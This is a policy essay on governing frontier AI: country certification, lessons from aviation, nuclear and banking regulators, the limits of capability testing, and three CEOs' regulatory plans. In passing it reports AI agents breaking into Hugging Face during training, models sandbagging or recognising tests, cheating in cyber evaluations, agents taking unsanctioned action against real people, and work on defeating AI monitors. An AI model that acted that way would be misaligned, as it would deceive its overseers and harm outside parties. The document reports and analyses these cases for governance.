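3. The organization checks whether the law meets the standard and whether the regulator can enforce it. If so, it certifies the country. It does not certify companies.
4. Certified countries refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, or goods that AI from those countries helped to make. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to them.
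5. Once the system is established, a country may have to apply these trade bans itself in order to keep its certificate.

This would give an international body more responsibility than it has in aviation. ICAO reports what its auditors find, and the FAA and the European Commission then make their own judgments. The AI organization would itself pass or fail each country, so governments would have more reason to pressure it.

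The fifth step addresses an old weakness of international agreements. Punishing an offender usually hurts the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it. Under this step, a government that failed to apply the bans would risk losing its own certificate, so countries would have to organise to avoid enforcement rather than to bring it about. Trager and colleagues admit that the stricter version would be harder to launch and that it could collapse if a few big markets left.

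Under one proposal, national law might require three kinds of licence. The first would cover each model trained with more than a set amount of computation, perhaps 10²⁴ operations. The second would cover the companies that train such models, and would depend on their security and past conduct. The third would cover large data centres, perhaps those with over 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report when customers trained frontier models.

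The computing threshold is already out of date. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × training tokens), a model with 70 billion parameters passes 10²⁴ operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, used several times that much computation. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the threshold, but revising it could reveal secrets. If an American company learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the threshold should fall to 10²³. To explain why, the American government might have to tell the organization, and possibly China, that such a method existed.

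Protecting developers' secrets is also one reason to certify countries rather than companies. Under an arrangement like the nuclear agency's, foreign inspectors might learn how a developer builds its models. The proposal would instead have the national regulator deal with the developer and the organization examine the regulator. Smaller countries could ask the organization to monitor their companies, though their own governments would still impose any penalties.

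The trade bans would probably be legal. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life or national security, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. There is also some evidence that such bans work. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely than others to achieve their economic and social aims.

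### How an invented country would fare

Suppose a country called Velmar has one frontier developer with sales of $1 billion a year, $700 million of them in certified countries. Velmar passes the required law, appoints a regulator with 15 staff and applies for a certificate. The auditors find nothing wrong with the law, but they refuse the certificate because the country's biggest data centre rented thousands of chips to an unlicensed developer for four months and the regulator had never inspected the centre.

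The certified countries stop buying Velmar's AI and stop selling it chips. The developer loses $700 million a year in sales, while a proper inspectorate would cost the government perhaps $30 million. Velmar fines the data centre, pays the organization to carry out inspections while Velmar trains its own staff, and gets its certificate the following year. The proposal is designed to produce this outcome. If the developer had sold only $20 million of AI to certified countries, the government might have chosen to go without the certificate, at least until it needed more chips.

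The case would be harder if a factory in Velmar used an uncertified model to design car brakes, because a customs officer abroad could not tell from looking at the brakes how they were designed. It would also be harder if the unlicensed developer published its model's parameters. People in certified countries could then download the model, and refusing Velmar a certificate would not delete their copies. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls will have to develop further, but this is not yet a solution.

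Finally, Velmar might be the United States. To punish it, other countries would have to give up most of the leading models and the chips they need to build their own. This would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the United States, so they would probably invent a reason to issue the certificate. The system could push smaller countries to meet a standard the United States already accepted, but it could hardly force the United States to accept one.

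### How close are the comparisons?

The table compares what each body controls and how long it took to develop some form of working enforcement.

| Body | What it controls | Is that scarce and visible? | Time from founding to working enforcement | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Governments' supervision of aviation | Yes: airliners are expensive and hard to hide | 52 years, to mandatory audits (1947–1999) | Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
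| IAEA | Nuclear material | Scarce, but a country can hide a plant | About 15 years, to inspection of all declared material (1957–1972) | Iraq's secret weapons programme |
| FATF | Governments' rules against money laundering | Neither, though banks keep records | 11 years, to the first blacklist (1989–2000) | Danske Bank's Estonian branch |
| Basel Committee | Bank capital | Scarce, and visible in accounts, but the risks may not be | 18 years, to the deadline for the first capital rules (1974–1992) | Northern Rock |
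| Proposed AI organization | Governments' supervision of AI | Advanced chips and large data centres are; finished models are neither | Not founded | None yet |

People who compare AI to nuclear technology usually have chips in mind, since both chips and enriched uranium come from a few specialised suppliers. But training a dangerous model doesn't use up the chips, and the finished model can run on other chips elsewhere. In that respect AI is more like money, since people can send both abroad within seconds, although the sender of a model keeps a copy. FATF makes banks responsible for knowing their customers rather than trying to follow every banknote, and its record is somewhat encouraging. Cloud companies could similarly find out who is renting thousands of chips and why, although this wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres.

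The time each body took is less encouraging, since even FATF, the fastest, needed 11 years to produce a blacklist, and frontier models change within months. An AI organization could move faster by copying audit methods that earlier bodies had to invent. But much of the delay was political and ended only after something went wrong. American inspections of foreign regulators began after the crash near New York, the stronger nuclear agreement came after the discovery in Iraq, and the Basel Committee was formed after Herstatt collapsed. The break-in at Hugging Face has not yet led to a new institution for AI.

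### Can any of these models be copied?

Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) examine the nuclear agency, ICAO, the climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper. They conclude that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" to deal with frontier AI.

They argue against a nuclear-style agency because inspectors need an agreed standard to inspect against, and AI has none. They counted only a few dozen leading experts who could test models at the time. They add that such an agency deals with governments, while private companies build the models. They also argue against an AI version of ICAO, saying that a global treaty would be extremely hard to negotiate and that two years is too long to wait for a standard. Aviation rules also deal mainly with certifying and operating a fairly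 stable kind of machine, whereas much of the danger from AI arises during research and development.

The last objection has become stronger since 2023, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and tests, before any customer could use the model involved. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered the incident. Trager and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this objection, because it would require developers to apply for a licence before they began training.

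The objections about treaties and speed are weaker against a proposal to certify countries. Hausenloy and Dennis do not examine FATF or the Basel Committee, neither of which needed a treaty. Some parts of an AI standard would also last longer than two years. An auditor could check every year whether a regulator can enter a data centre, demand a model for testing and stop a release, and these checks do not depend on what the newest model can do. Thresholds and test questions do need frequent changes, but a smaller technical group could update them without reopening the whole agreement.

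Their objection about companies is only half right. Airlines and banks are mostly private too, and governments supervise them under international standards. AI is unusual because a few companies know more about it than any regulator, and they are based mainly in two rival countries, the United States and China. The two countries already share rules for flying. Chinese law recognises foreign aircraft and crew certificates that meet ICAO's minimum standards, and American regulators judge other countries by the same standards. But aviation is an easier case, because neither country fears that making airliners safer will lose it a military lead.

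Hausenloy and Dennis recommend that the UN build consensus and leave technical regulation to others for now. They thought the climate panel was the most promising first step of the four, and the UN has since created its own panel on AI. Their conclusion is a sound warning against copying any institution whole, but it gives little reason to avoid borrowing parts, which they themselves favour: aviation's audits of regulators, the nuclear agency's protection of secrets, FATF's separate ratings for laws and results, and Basel's adoption of standards through national law.

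None of these parts supplies the standard itself. ICAO's auditors can call a regulator inadequate because 12,000 standards and practices describe what an adequate one enforces, and a bank supervisor in 1988 could start from a minimum capital ratio of 8%. The auditors in Velmar could establish that nobody had inspected a data centre, but they could not judge the developer's safety tests until somebody had worked out what a good enough test would be.

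## Can the safety of advanced AI be tested well enough to set standards?

Testers can already show that an AI model can break into a well-defended computer network, but they cannot show that a model is safe. A model that fails at a dangerous task in testing might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools. An international body could therefore now standardise how laboratories run and report their tests, but treating any score as proof of safety would be premature.

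### What the Oxford interviews found

Roberts and Ziosi concluded in 2025, from 50 interviews, that established standards bodies are well placed to write rules about settled matters but badly placed to keep up with frontier models. They interviewed people from competing organisations and people in government and business who use standards, as well as people who write them, partly because the writers have an interest in producing more. One interviewee said that some standards-makers think ISO should address every problem.

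Interviewees said the main international standards bodies have a good reputation among governments and companies, sound procedures and members from much of the world. They also described four weaknesses. Companies have little reason to adopt voluntary safety standards. Committees accustomed to measuring devices struggle with disputes about values, and one ISO/IEC report on bias avoided such disputes by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. Participation is uneven, and the process is slow.

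Wider participation can slow the process further. One interviewee estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, which is as long as ISO's quickest projects. Some newcomers reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled. Large technology companies can place people on several national committees and so influence several countries' votes.

Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace the old ones, as happened with internet standards. They rejected this because AI safety rules need outside pressure, which internet standards did not, and the old bodies already work with the governments and certifiers that can supply it. They also decided against relying on ISO's fast-track procedures, which are still slow compared with AI development and give committees less time to notice when a company has written a rule in its own favour.

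Instead, they recommend dividing the work. Standards bodies would handle well-established, "trailing-edge" issues, such as how a company manages risk. Business consortia and state AI safety institutes would write the "leading-edge" technical specifications, such as methods for testing the newest models. This would require the organisations to work closely together. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, has a formal liaison with the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, but the committee's ties with the institutes looked weak.

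Roberts and Ziosi did not intend their test case, fairness, to represent every AI issue. For dangerous abilities, disputes about values should be milder and the problem of speed should be worse, so the advice probably still holds. But if ISO told developers to test for cyberattack skill by the best current methods, a developer-funded consortium that chose those methods would decide how hard the test was.

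### How quickly a standard would go out of date

ISO committees can choose an 18-, 24- or 36-month track for developing a standard, counted from the approval of a proposal. An older ISO planner listed three years as the default and two as accelerated. On the 24- and 36-month tracks, translation, voting, replies to comments and publication take up roughly the last 12 months, so even a draft written very quickly would take about a year to publish.

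AI progress in mathematics shows how much can change in that time. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. If ISO had approved a project in July 2025 to set a pass mark on this test, it would have published the standard in January 2027 at the earliest, four months after the test had stopped being useful for comparing the best models. On the 36-month track, it would have published the standard in July 2028, 22 months after that point.

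One proposal for a new frontier standards body includes quarterly updates. The FrontierMath score rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month, or about 20 points a quarter, so the body would have had four chances to replace the test before a model nearly mastered it. But it would also need new tests to switch to. Zero Energy took five months to build, so producing a test of that kind every three months would require at least two teams working at once.

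A test that every new model passes can still be useful if passing it triggers stricter safeguards. It becomes inadequate when the standards body has to distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

### What a test result depends on

A model's score can depend heavily on how many tokens the tester lets it use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a hacking task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. It estimates that the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million.

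Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that could manage eight-hour tasks. A laboratory that tested a model with the small token budget would conclude that it didn't need the safeguards, while a laboratory that used the large budget would conclude that it did, even though both had run the test properly. A budget that was adequate last year may also be too small now, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

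A larger budget doesn't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. METR (2026) suggests reporting a plain score where the budget hardly affects it, and a measure that accounts for the budget where it does. AISI wants testers to report how scores change as the budget grows. It is also working on a way to tell when a budget is large enough, by checking whether more tokens still let the model solve harder tasks. A standard could require that check without naming a number of tokens, so nobody would have to rewrite it for each new model.

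Results also differ between versions of the same model. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the simulated networks AISI was using at the time. A certificate based on the earlier version would have understated what the later one could do.

The choice of test can matter just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished. On the 226 hacking challenges described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol solved 34 (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). Both tests show an improvement, but it looks much larger on Zero Energy. A standard that cleared any model scoring below 50% on the 226 challenges would have cleared Astra, even though it can take over a hardened network.

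Testers who leave a model's safeguards on measure how well those safeguards resist attempts to get round them. In OpenAI's own tests of its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts, so the true figure could be very different. A standard would still have to specify how many attempts a tester gets.

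The hardest condition to control is what the model can work out about the test. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly, which testers call sandbagging.

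In an exercise on sandbagging that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models. The second team evaluated ten methods and could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Training a model further on the task usually brought out the hidden ability, but outside testers seldom have enough access to do this.

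High scores can also mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did as well as whether it reached the goal, and a standard should require both.

### The conditions behind the Zero Energy result

Zero Energy is a good test case for a standard because AISI disclosed many of the conditions it was run under. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it without human help. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The table draws on the conditions listed by Help Net Security and in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

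| Condition a standard would have to fix | In Zero Energy | What it means for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | A version from before release | Customers may get a different one |
| Safeguards | Off | Shows skill, not what an ordinary customer can do |
| Starting point | Further inside the network than AISI intended | Made the task easier |
| Defenders | Automated protection, with nobody responding | Says nothing about avoiding detection |
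| Security settings | One Windows protection off for technical reasons; updates from before September 2026 | Probably made the task easier |
| Size and contents | Small, with no cloud services or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |
| Internet access | Off | The model could not look anything up |
| Spending | A median of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra | A larger budget might have improved the results |
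| Human help | None | Does not show how much a model could help a human attacker |
| Goal | Control of the research division's Windows computers | Does not show whether a model could cause lasting damage |

Some of these conditions helped the models and others held them back, so nobody can simply adjust the result to predict what would happen at a real company. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his comment that many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

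AISI will test two starting points in the next version, one outside the network and one inside it, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This will separate skill at breaking in from skill at moving around afterwards. But the new results will be hard to compare with the old ones unless AISI runs the earlier models again. A standard would need numbered versions of each test and a rule about when laboratories must retest older models.

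Despite these limits, the result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has the skill. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 5% of the time, so the real rate under these conditions is probably higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, since AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

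Showing that something almost never happens takes far more runs. Suppose a standard allowed a model to break a safety rule no more than once in 1,000 runs. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a breach to be equally confident that the model met it. If each run cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the test would cost about $500,000. The result would apply only to one version of the model in one set of conditions, and a model that detected the test could behave differently elsewhere.

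### Standards for outcomes, processes and reports

A standard could require developers to achieve a particular outcome, follow a particular process, or report what they did and found. These requirements need different amounts of scientific agreement.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by outcomes. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI says its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate the model Critical. But a laboratory that wanted to apply the threshold to another developer's model would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how secure a "hardened" one must be. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, acknowledges that setting and evaluating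 cyber thresholds can be difficult, and says that developers must also weigh how much the same skills help defenders.

A process standard, which certifies a developer's procedures rather than a particular model, avoids some of these difficulties. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. They prefer a process standard, as do some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed, and would have it cover a developer's continuous monitoring of its models. They also want a new body to state openly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

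Good testing procedures can fail even at an experienced laboratory. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. In October it described changes that made its test environment more secure. The old arrangements might well have met a process standard written a year earlier, so process standards also need regular revision, though probably less often than test questions do.

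A reporting standard needs the least agreement, because governments with different thresholds can still require every tester to disclose the budget, the number of runs and whether the safeguards were on. Some details would be dangerous to publish, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing results into public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what a model can do.

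| Type of standard | Example of a requirement | How an assessor could check it | Is it feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Apply stricter safeguards to any model that takes over a specified network in at least half of its runs | Repeat the test | For a few skills, as a trigger for safeguards; not as proof of safety |
| Process | Test every major version, and raise the budget until the results stop improving | Inspect records and repeat a sample of tests | Mostly, though methods for detecting sandbagging are still weak |
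| Reporting | Disclose the version, tools, budget, safeguards and number of runs behind each score | Compare the report with the laboratory's logs | Yes |

An international body should probably begin with reporting rules, because comparable reports would give it evidence for writing better rules about processes and outcomes. But a developer could publish an alarming result, release the model anyway, and still comply. Governments that want to prevent this need outcome rules for the few abilities that laboratories can already measure, though these rules will miss models whose abilities do not appear in tests.

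### Could an outsider confirm that a developer complies?

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies currently grant such experts access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. They propose multi-year agreements that tie a company's funding of the body to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

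Outsiders can already test unreleased models, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The 30-day review period Hassabis has proposed is long enough to run a test like Zero Energy but much too short to build one. The review would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

An assessor also needs to know that the released model is the one the laboratory tested. The laboratory can compute a short digital fingerprint from the file of parameters, and anyone with access to the released file can check that it gives the same fingerprint. But even a tiny change to the parameters changes the fingerprint, so a different fingerprint does not show whether an update matters. Fingerprints also do not cover filters and other safeguards that run outside the model.

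An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company, can examine internal models and watch how staff run their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in the autumn of 2026 to admit some. It is too early to know how well this works. In related research, an AISI team tries to defeat the systems frontier companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and it has published early lessons and a list of unsolved problems. An embedded evaluator could check that a company acts on such findings, but would struggle to discover a project the company had deliberately hidden. The arrangement also needs the host's consent, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese state laboratory admitting an American evaluator, or an American laboratory admitting a Chinese one.

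**Reporting of computing power.** Inspectors could compare the computation that a developer declares with what its data centre could have done:

computation = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer declares one model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), training it took 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors find that the data centre ran 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and used 40% of its capacity, the chips performed 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in total. The difference of 1.7 × 10²⁵ would be enough to train an undeclared model above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. But the difference disappears if the chips used only 29% of their capacity. Failed training runs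 and ordinary experiments could explain it too.

Inspectors would need detailed operating records, which companies have but may not want to share. Reports on training would miss part of the danger, because a model's abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses after training. A user who used 20 times as many tokens on a hacking task could get much better results from the same model.

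**Data-centre verification.** A government that distrusts a developer's records, or another government's, would need evidence from the chips themselves. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a full account of the training run. Inspectors would take records from a sample of chips, repeat small parts of the run and check that the results matched. They would have to do this somewhere both sides trusted, because a model's parameters are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

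Inspectors might need to check only a small sample of chips. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the developer secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden project, inspectors who pick 60 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 5,000. This calculation assumes that each chip's record is accurate, but a state that owns the chips has years to take them apart and learn how to falsify the records. Researchers have suggested tamper-resistant hardware and separate devices that monitor the traffic between chips, but nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined government.

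Inspectors also cannot sample chips in a building they don't know about. They could look for undeclared data centres by checking chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. A site with 100,000 advanced chips would be hard to hide because it needs more than 100 megawatts of power. A smaller site would be easier to hide, and might still be able to run a stolen model or train an existing one to ignore its safeguards.

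## What have developers proposed and agreed among themselves?

Until inspectors have better tools, outsiders will mostly see what developers choose to show them. Since 2023 the leading developers have agreed to share some safety information, publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and let a few evaluators into their offices. Their chief executives have also asked governments to regulate them. But nothing the companies have agreed among themselves lets an outsider stop a model's release, and their plan for a joint standards body no longer includes the government supervision that would have made it more credible.

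### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes papers on testing and risk management, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about threats, dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their models. TechCentral calls Elon Musk's xAI the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, but major Chinese developers are not members either.

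Members all benefit from this exchange, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. They have less incentive to criticise each other's decisions to release a model, and the Forum has no power to overrule those decisions.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. This time xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI took part. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say which levels of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels.

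Companies mostly kept their promise to publish frameworks, but did less well on the other two promises. All twelve companies whose frameworks METR has compared were signatories, though xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. Few frameworks put a number on intolerable risk, and Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional promise in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. No one was responsible for deciding whether that retreat broke the commitments. The commitments also lack whistleblower protections, which most comparable frameworks include, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Still, the commitments got companies to write their policies down, which probably made it easier for California to require this by law in 2025.

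### Three proposals from the summer of 2026

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI between 10 June and 14 July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out how much the plans have in common. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before release, the United States to take the lead, and smaller developers to be largely exempt. They disagree about who should have the power to block a release.

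Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the strictest rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model, much as the American aviation regulator, the FAA, can ground an aeroplane. He had earlier favoured laws that only required disclosure, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how good models had become at hacking. His rules would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

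Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a framework from the same month. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to engage an independent evaluator, who could use its best models, read its unredacted risk report and publish any disagreement. Under one option, a government agency could then act in any of four situations:

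1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. In the first three situations, it could act without proving that a model is dangerous, which is useful when the science of testing is so immature.

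Axios says Amodei's agency could block releases "from Day 1", but Anthropic would let governments begin with lighter enforcement. Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each penalty. In practice, the plan may therefore differ less from the other two than it first appears, at least in the beginning.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The spending thresholds partly address this criticism, because they would exempt a start-up. But they would also exempt a company that earns $200 million a year, spends $800 million on research, and uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that can take over hardened networks. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria every year and accepts that a threshold based on a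 model's abilities may make sense later.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international body for AI. In February he told a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA", the UN's nuclear agency, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports. In June he suggested an international forum to heads of government at the G7, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). In the Financial Times on 1 July, he described a forum in which governments and independent experts would set standards under American leadership, analyse what models can do, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

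Altman's plan has the least detail on enforcement, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls the open question. The forum's main penalty would be withholding access to models and markets. OpenAI's separate blueprint for American law, published about a week before Anthropic's framework, provides for evaluators but does not let them block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that policymakers would have to create much of what the blueprint depends on, including threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessments.

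In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposes an American standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when he published the plan. He stepped down in August and is now its chair, and says he will devote more time to policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

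| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main precedent | FAA | IAEA, with aviation and finance | FINRA |
| Funding | Government money or a common industry fund for evaluators | Left open | Mostly industry |
| Supervision | A government agency, with courts as a check | Governments and independent experts | The federal government |
| Trigger | Computing power, plus revenue or research spending | Left open, though OpenAI favours capability in American law | Benchmark scores |
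| Power to block a release | Yes, though enforcement could start lighter | Not specified; could withhold access to models and markets | None at first, then a required pass for the American market |
| International reach | A coalition of democracies that others can join | International from the start | American first, then a basis for shared standards |

### How FINRA works

FINRA, the Wall Street regulator that Hassabis wants to copy, is a private non-profit, but it gets most of its power from federal law. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the American public must join. Its members fund it through fees. It writes rules for them, examines their records and registers their staff. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally cannot keep serving the public.

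The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. To change a rule, FINRA normally has to submit the text to the SEC, which asks for public comments and can reject the change. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably does not let a private body take such a step alone. A private AI body that tried to keep models off the market would face the same objection.

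FINRA's history shows the risk of a narrow mandate. Bernard Madoff, who had earlier been a senior figure in FINRA's predecessor, ran one of the largest frauds in history while his brokerage was a FINRA member. FINRA said afterwards that the fraud took place in his investment-advice business, which it had no authority to examine. An AI body limited to models awaiting release would similarly be unable to examine a developer's other models.

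### Hassabis's standards body, step by step

The standards body would first choose benchmarks and set a score for each. Any model that reached those scores would be "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its parameters were public. Other models, including those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Unlike Anthropic's thresholds, this rule would cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

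A developer might train its model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis doubts that many would want to, because being a recognised "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. He may be right while the review is voluntary, but prestige matters less to a developer once a failed test can cancel its launch.

It is less clear what happens when the body updates its benchmarks. Suppose the line is 60 points this year and the body raises it to 80 next year because the best models have improved. A new model that scores 70 would then escape review, although it would have been Frontier-class a year earlier and may be just as dangerous. If the body left the line at 60, more and more small developers would need a review. The choice should depend on whether defences have improved. A bank may have fixed the flaws that last year's models could exploit, but nobody can improve the human immune system that quickly.

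At the second step, developers would give the body their models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for cyber and biological dangers, attempts by AI agents to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. It would consult the developers when writing the first tests. Once it had enough expertise, it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model on the answers.

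In July, Nguyen and colleagues listed five questions that a FINRA-style body would have to answer, on independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Secret tests raise the national security question. FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but tests of frontier models soon would. A body with early access to every leading model would also attract the world's best spies. Hassabis would involve federal agencies and the national laboratories, which know how to keep secrets, but the intelligence services could end up running the body. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore let a small group with security clearances use government intelligence to improve the tests, without letting the government write them.

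Access and talent are also hard to secure because most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hassabis expects industry money to attract top staff. Nguyen and colleagues also want stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships in return for public service, so that evaluators don't treat the work as a step towards a job at a developer. Anthropic suggests a waiting period before evaluators can take such jobs. Good pay would help recruitment sooner than scholarships would, but a waiting period would make evaluator jobs less attractive to the people the body most needs.

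At the third step, Hassabis would make the review compulsory, but only once the tests had proved "effective and robust". That is a reasonable reply to the objection that nobody can yet measure frontier models well, but he does not specify who would decide that the tests were ready. If an organisation funded by developers made that decision, the developers would have an obvious interest in asking for more trials. A law could assign the decision to a federal agency and set a date for it.

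Finally, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis gives this, the boldest part of his plan, only half a sentence. He does not say what would trigger a slowdown, how long it might last or how anyone would check that companies had complied. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to delay new products could be seen as such a restraint. Courts have exempted some self-regulation in the securities business from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it closely. An AI body with real federal supervision might get similar protection, especially if Congress provided for it.

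Industry funding threatens independence at every step. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating business, in which banks paid agencies to rate the banks' own securities and many of the ratings proved worthless in 2008. The comparison is only partly fair, because a bank could switch to a more generous agency, whereas a brokerage cannot choose a regulator other than FINRA, which the industry also funds. A voluntary AI body would be more vulnerable than FINRA. If three developers each paid 30% of its budget, any one of them could withdraw that share by leaving.

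As a safeguard, FINRA has more public members than industry members on its board, and Hassabis wants a board with a majority of independent technical experts, according to TechCentral. Nguyen and colleagues think this is not enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. They would use only non-industry money to fund the work of defining "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and outside organisations such as RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights group, would carry out the evaluations. Anthropic proposes a common fund and, in high-stakes cases, assigning evaluators at random so that companies cannot choose a lenient one.

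These ideas are better than relying on the board alone, but they still require neutral funding. A compulsory levy might be the simplest source, since developers would pay but could not withdraw the money when they disliked a result.

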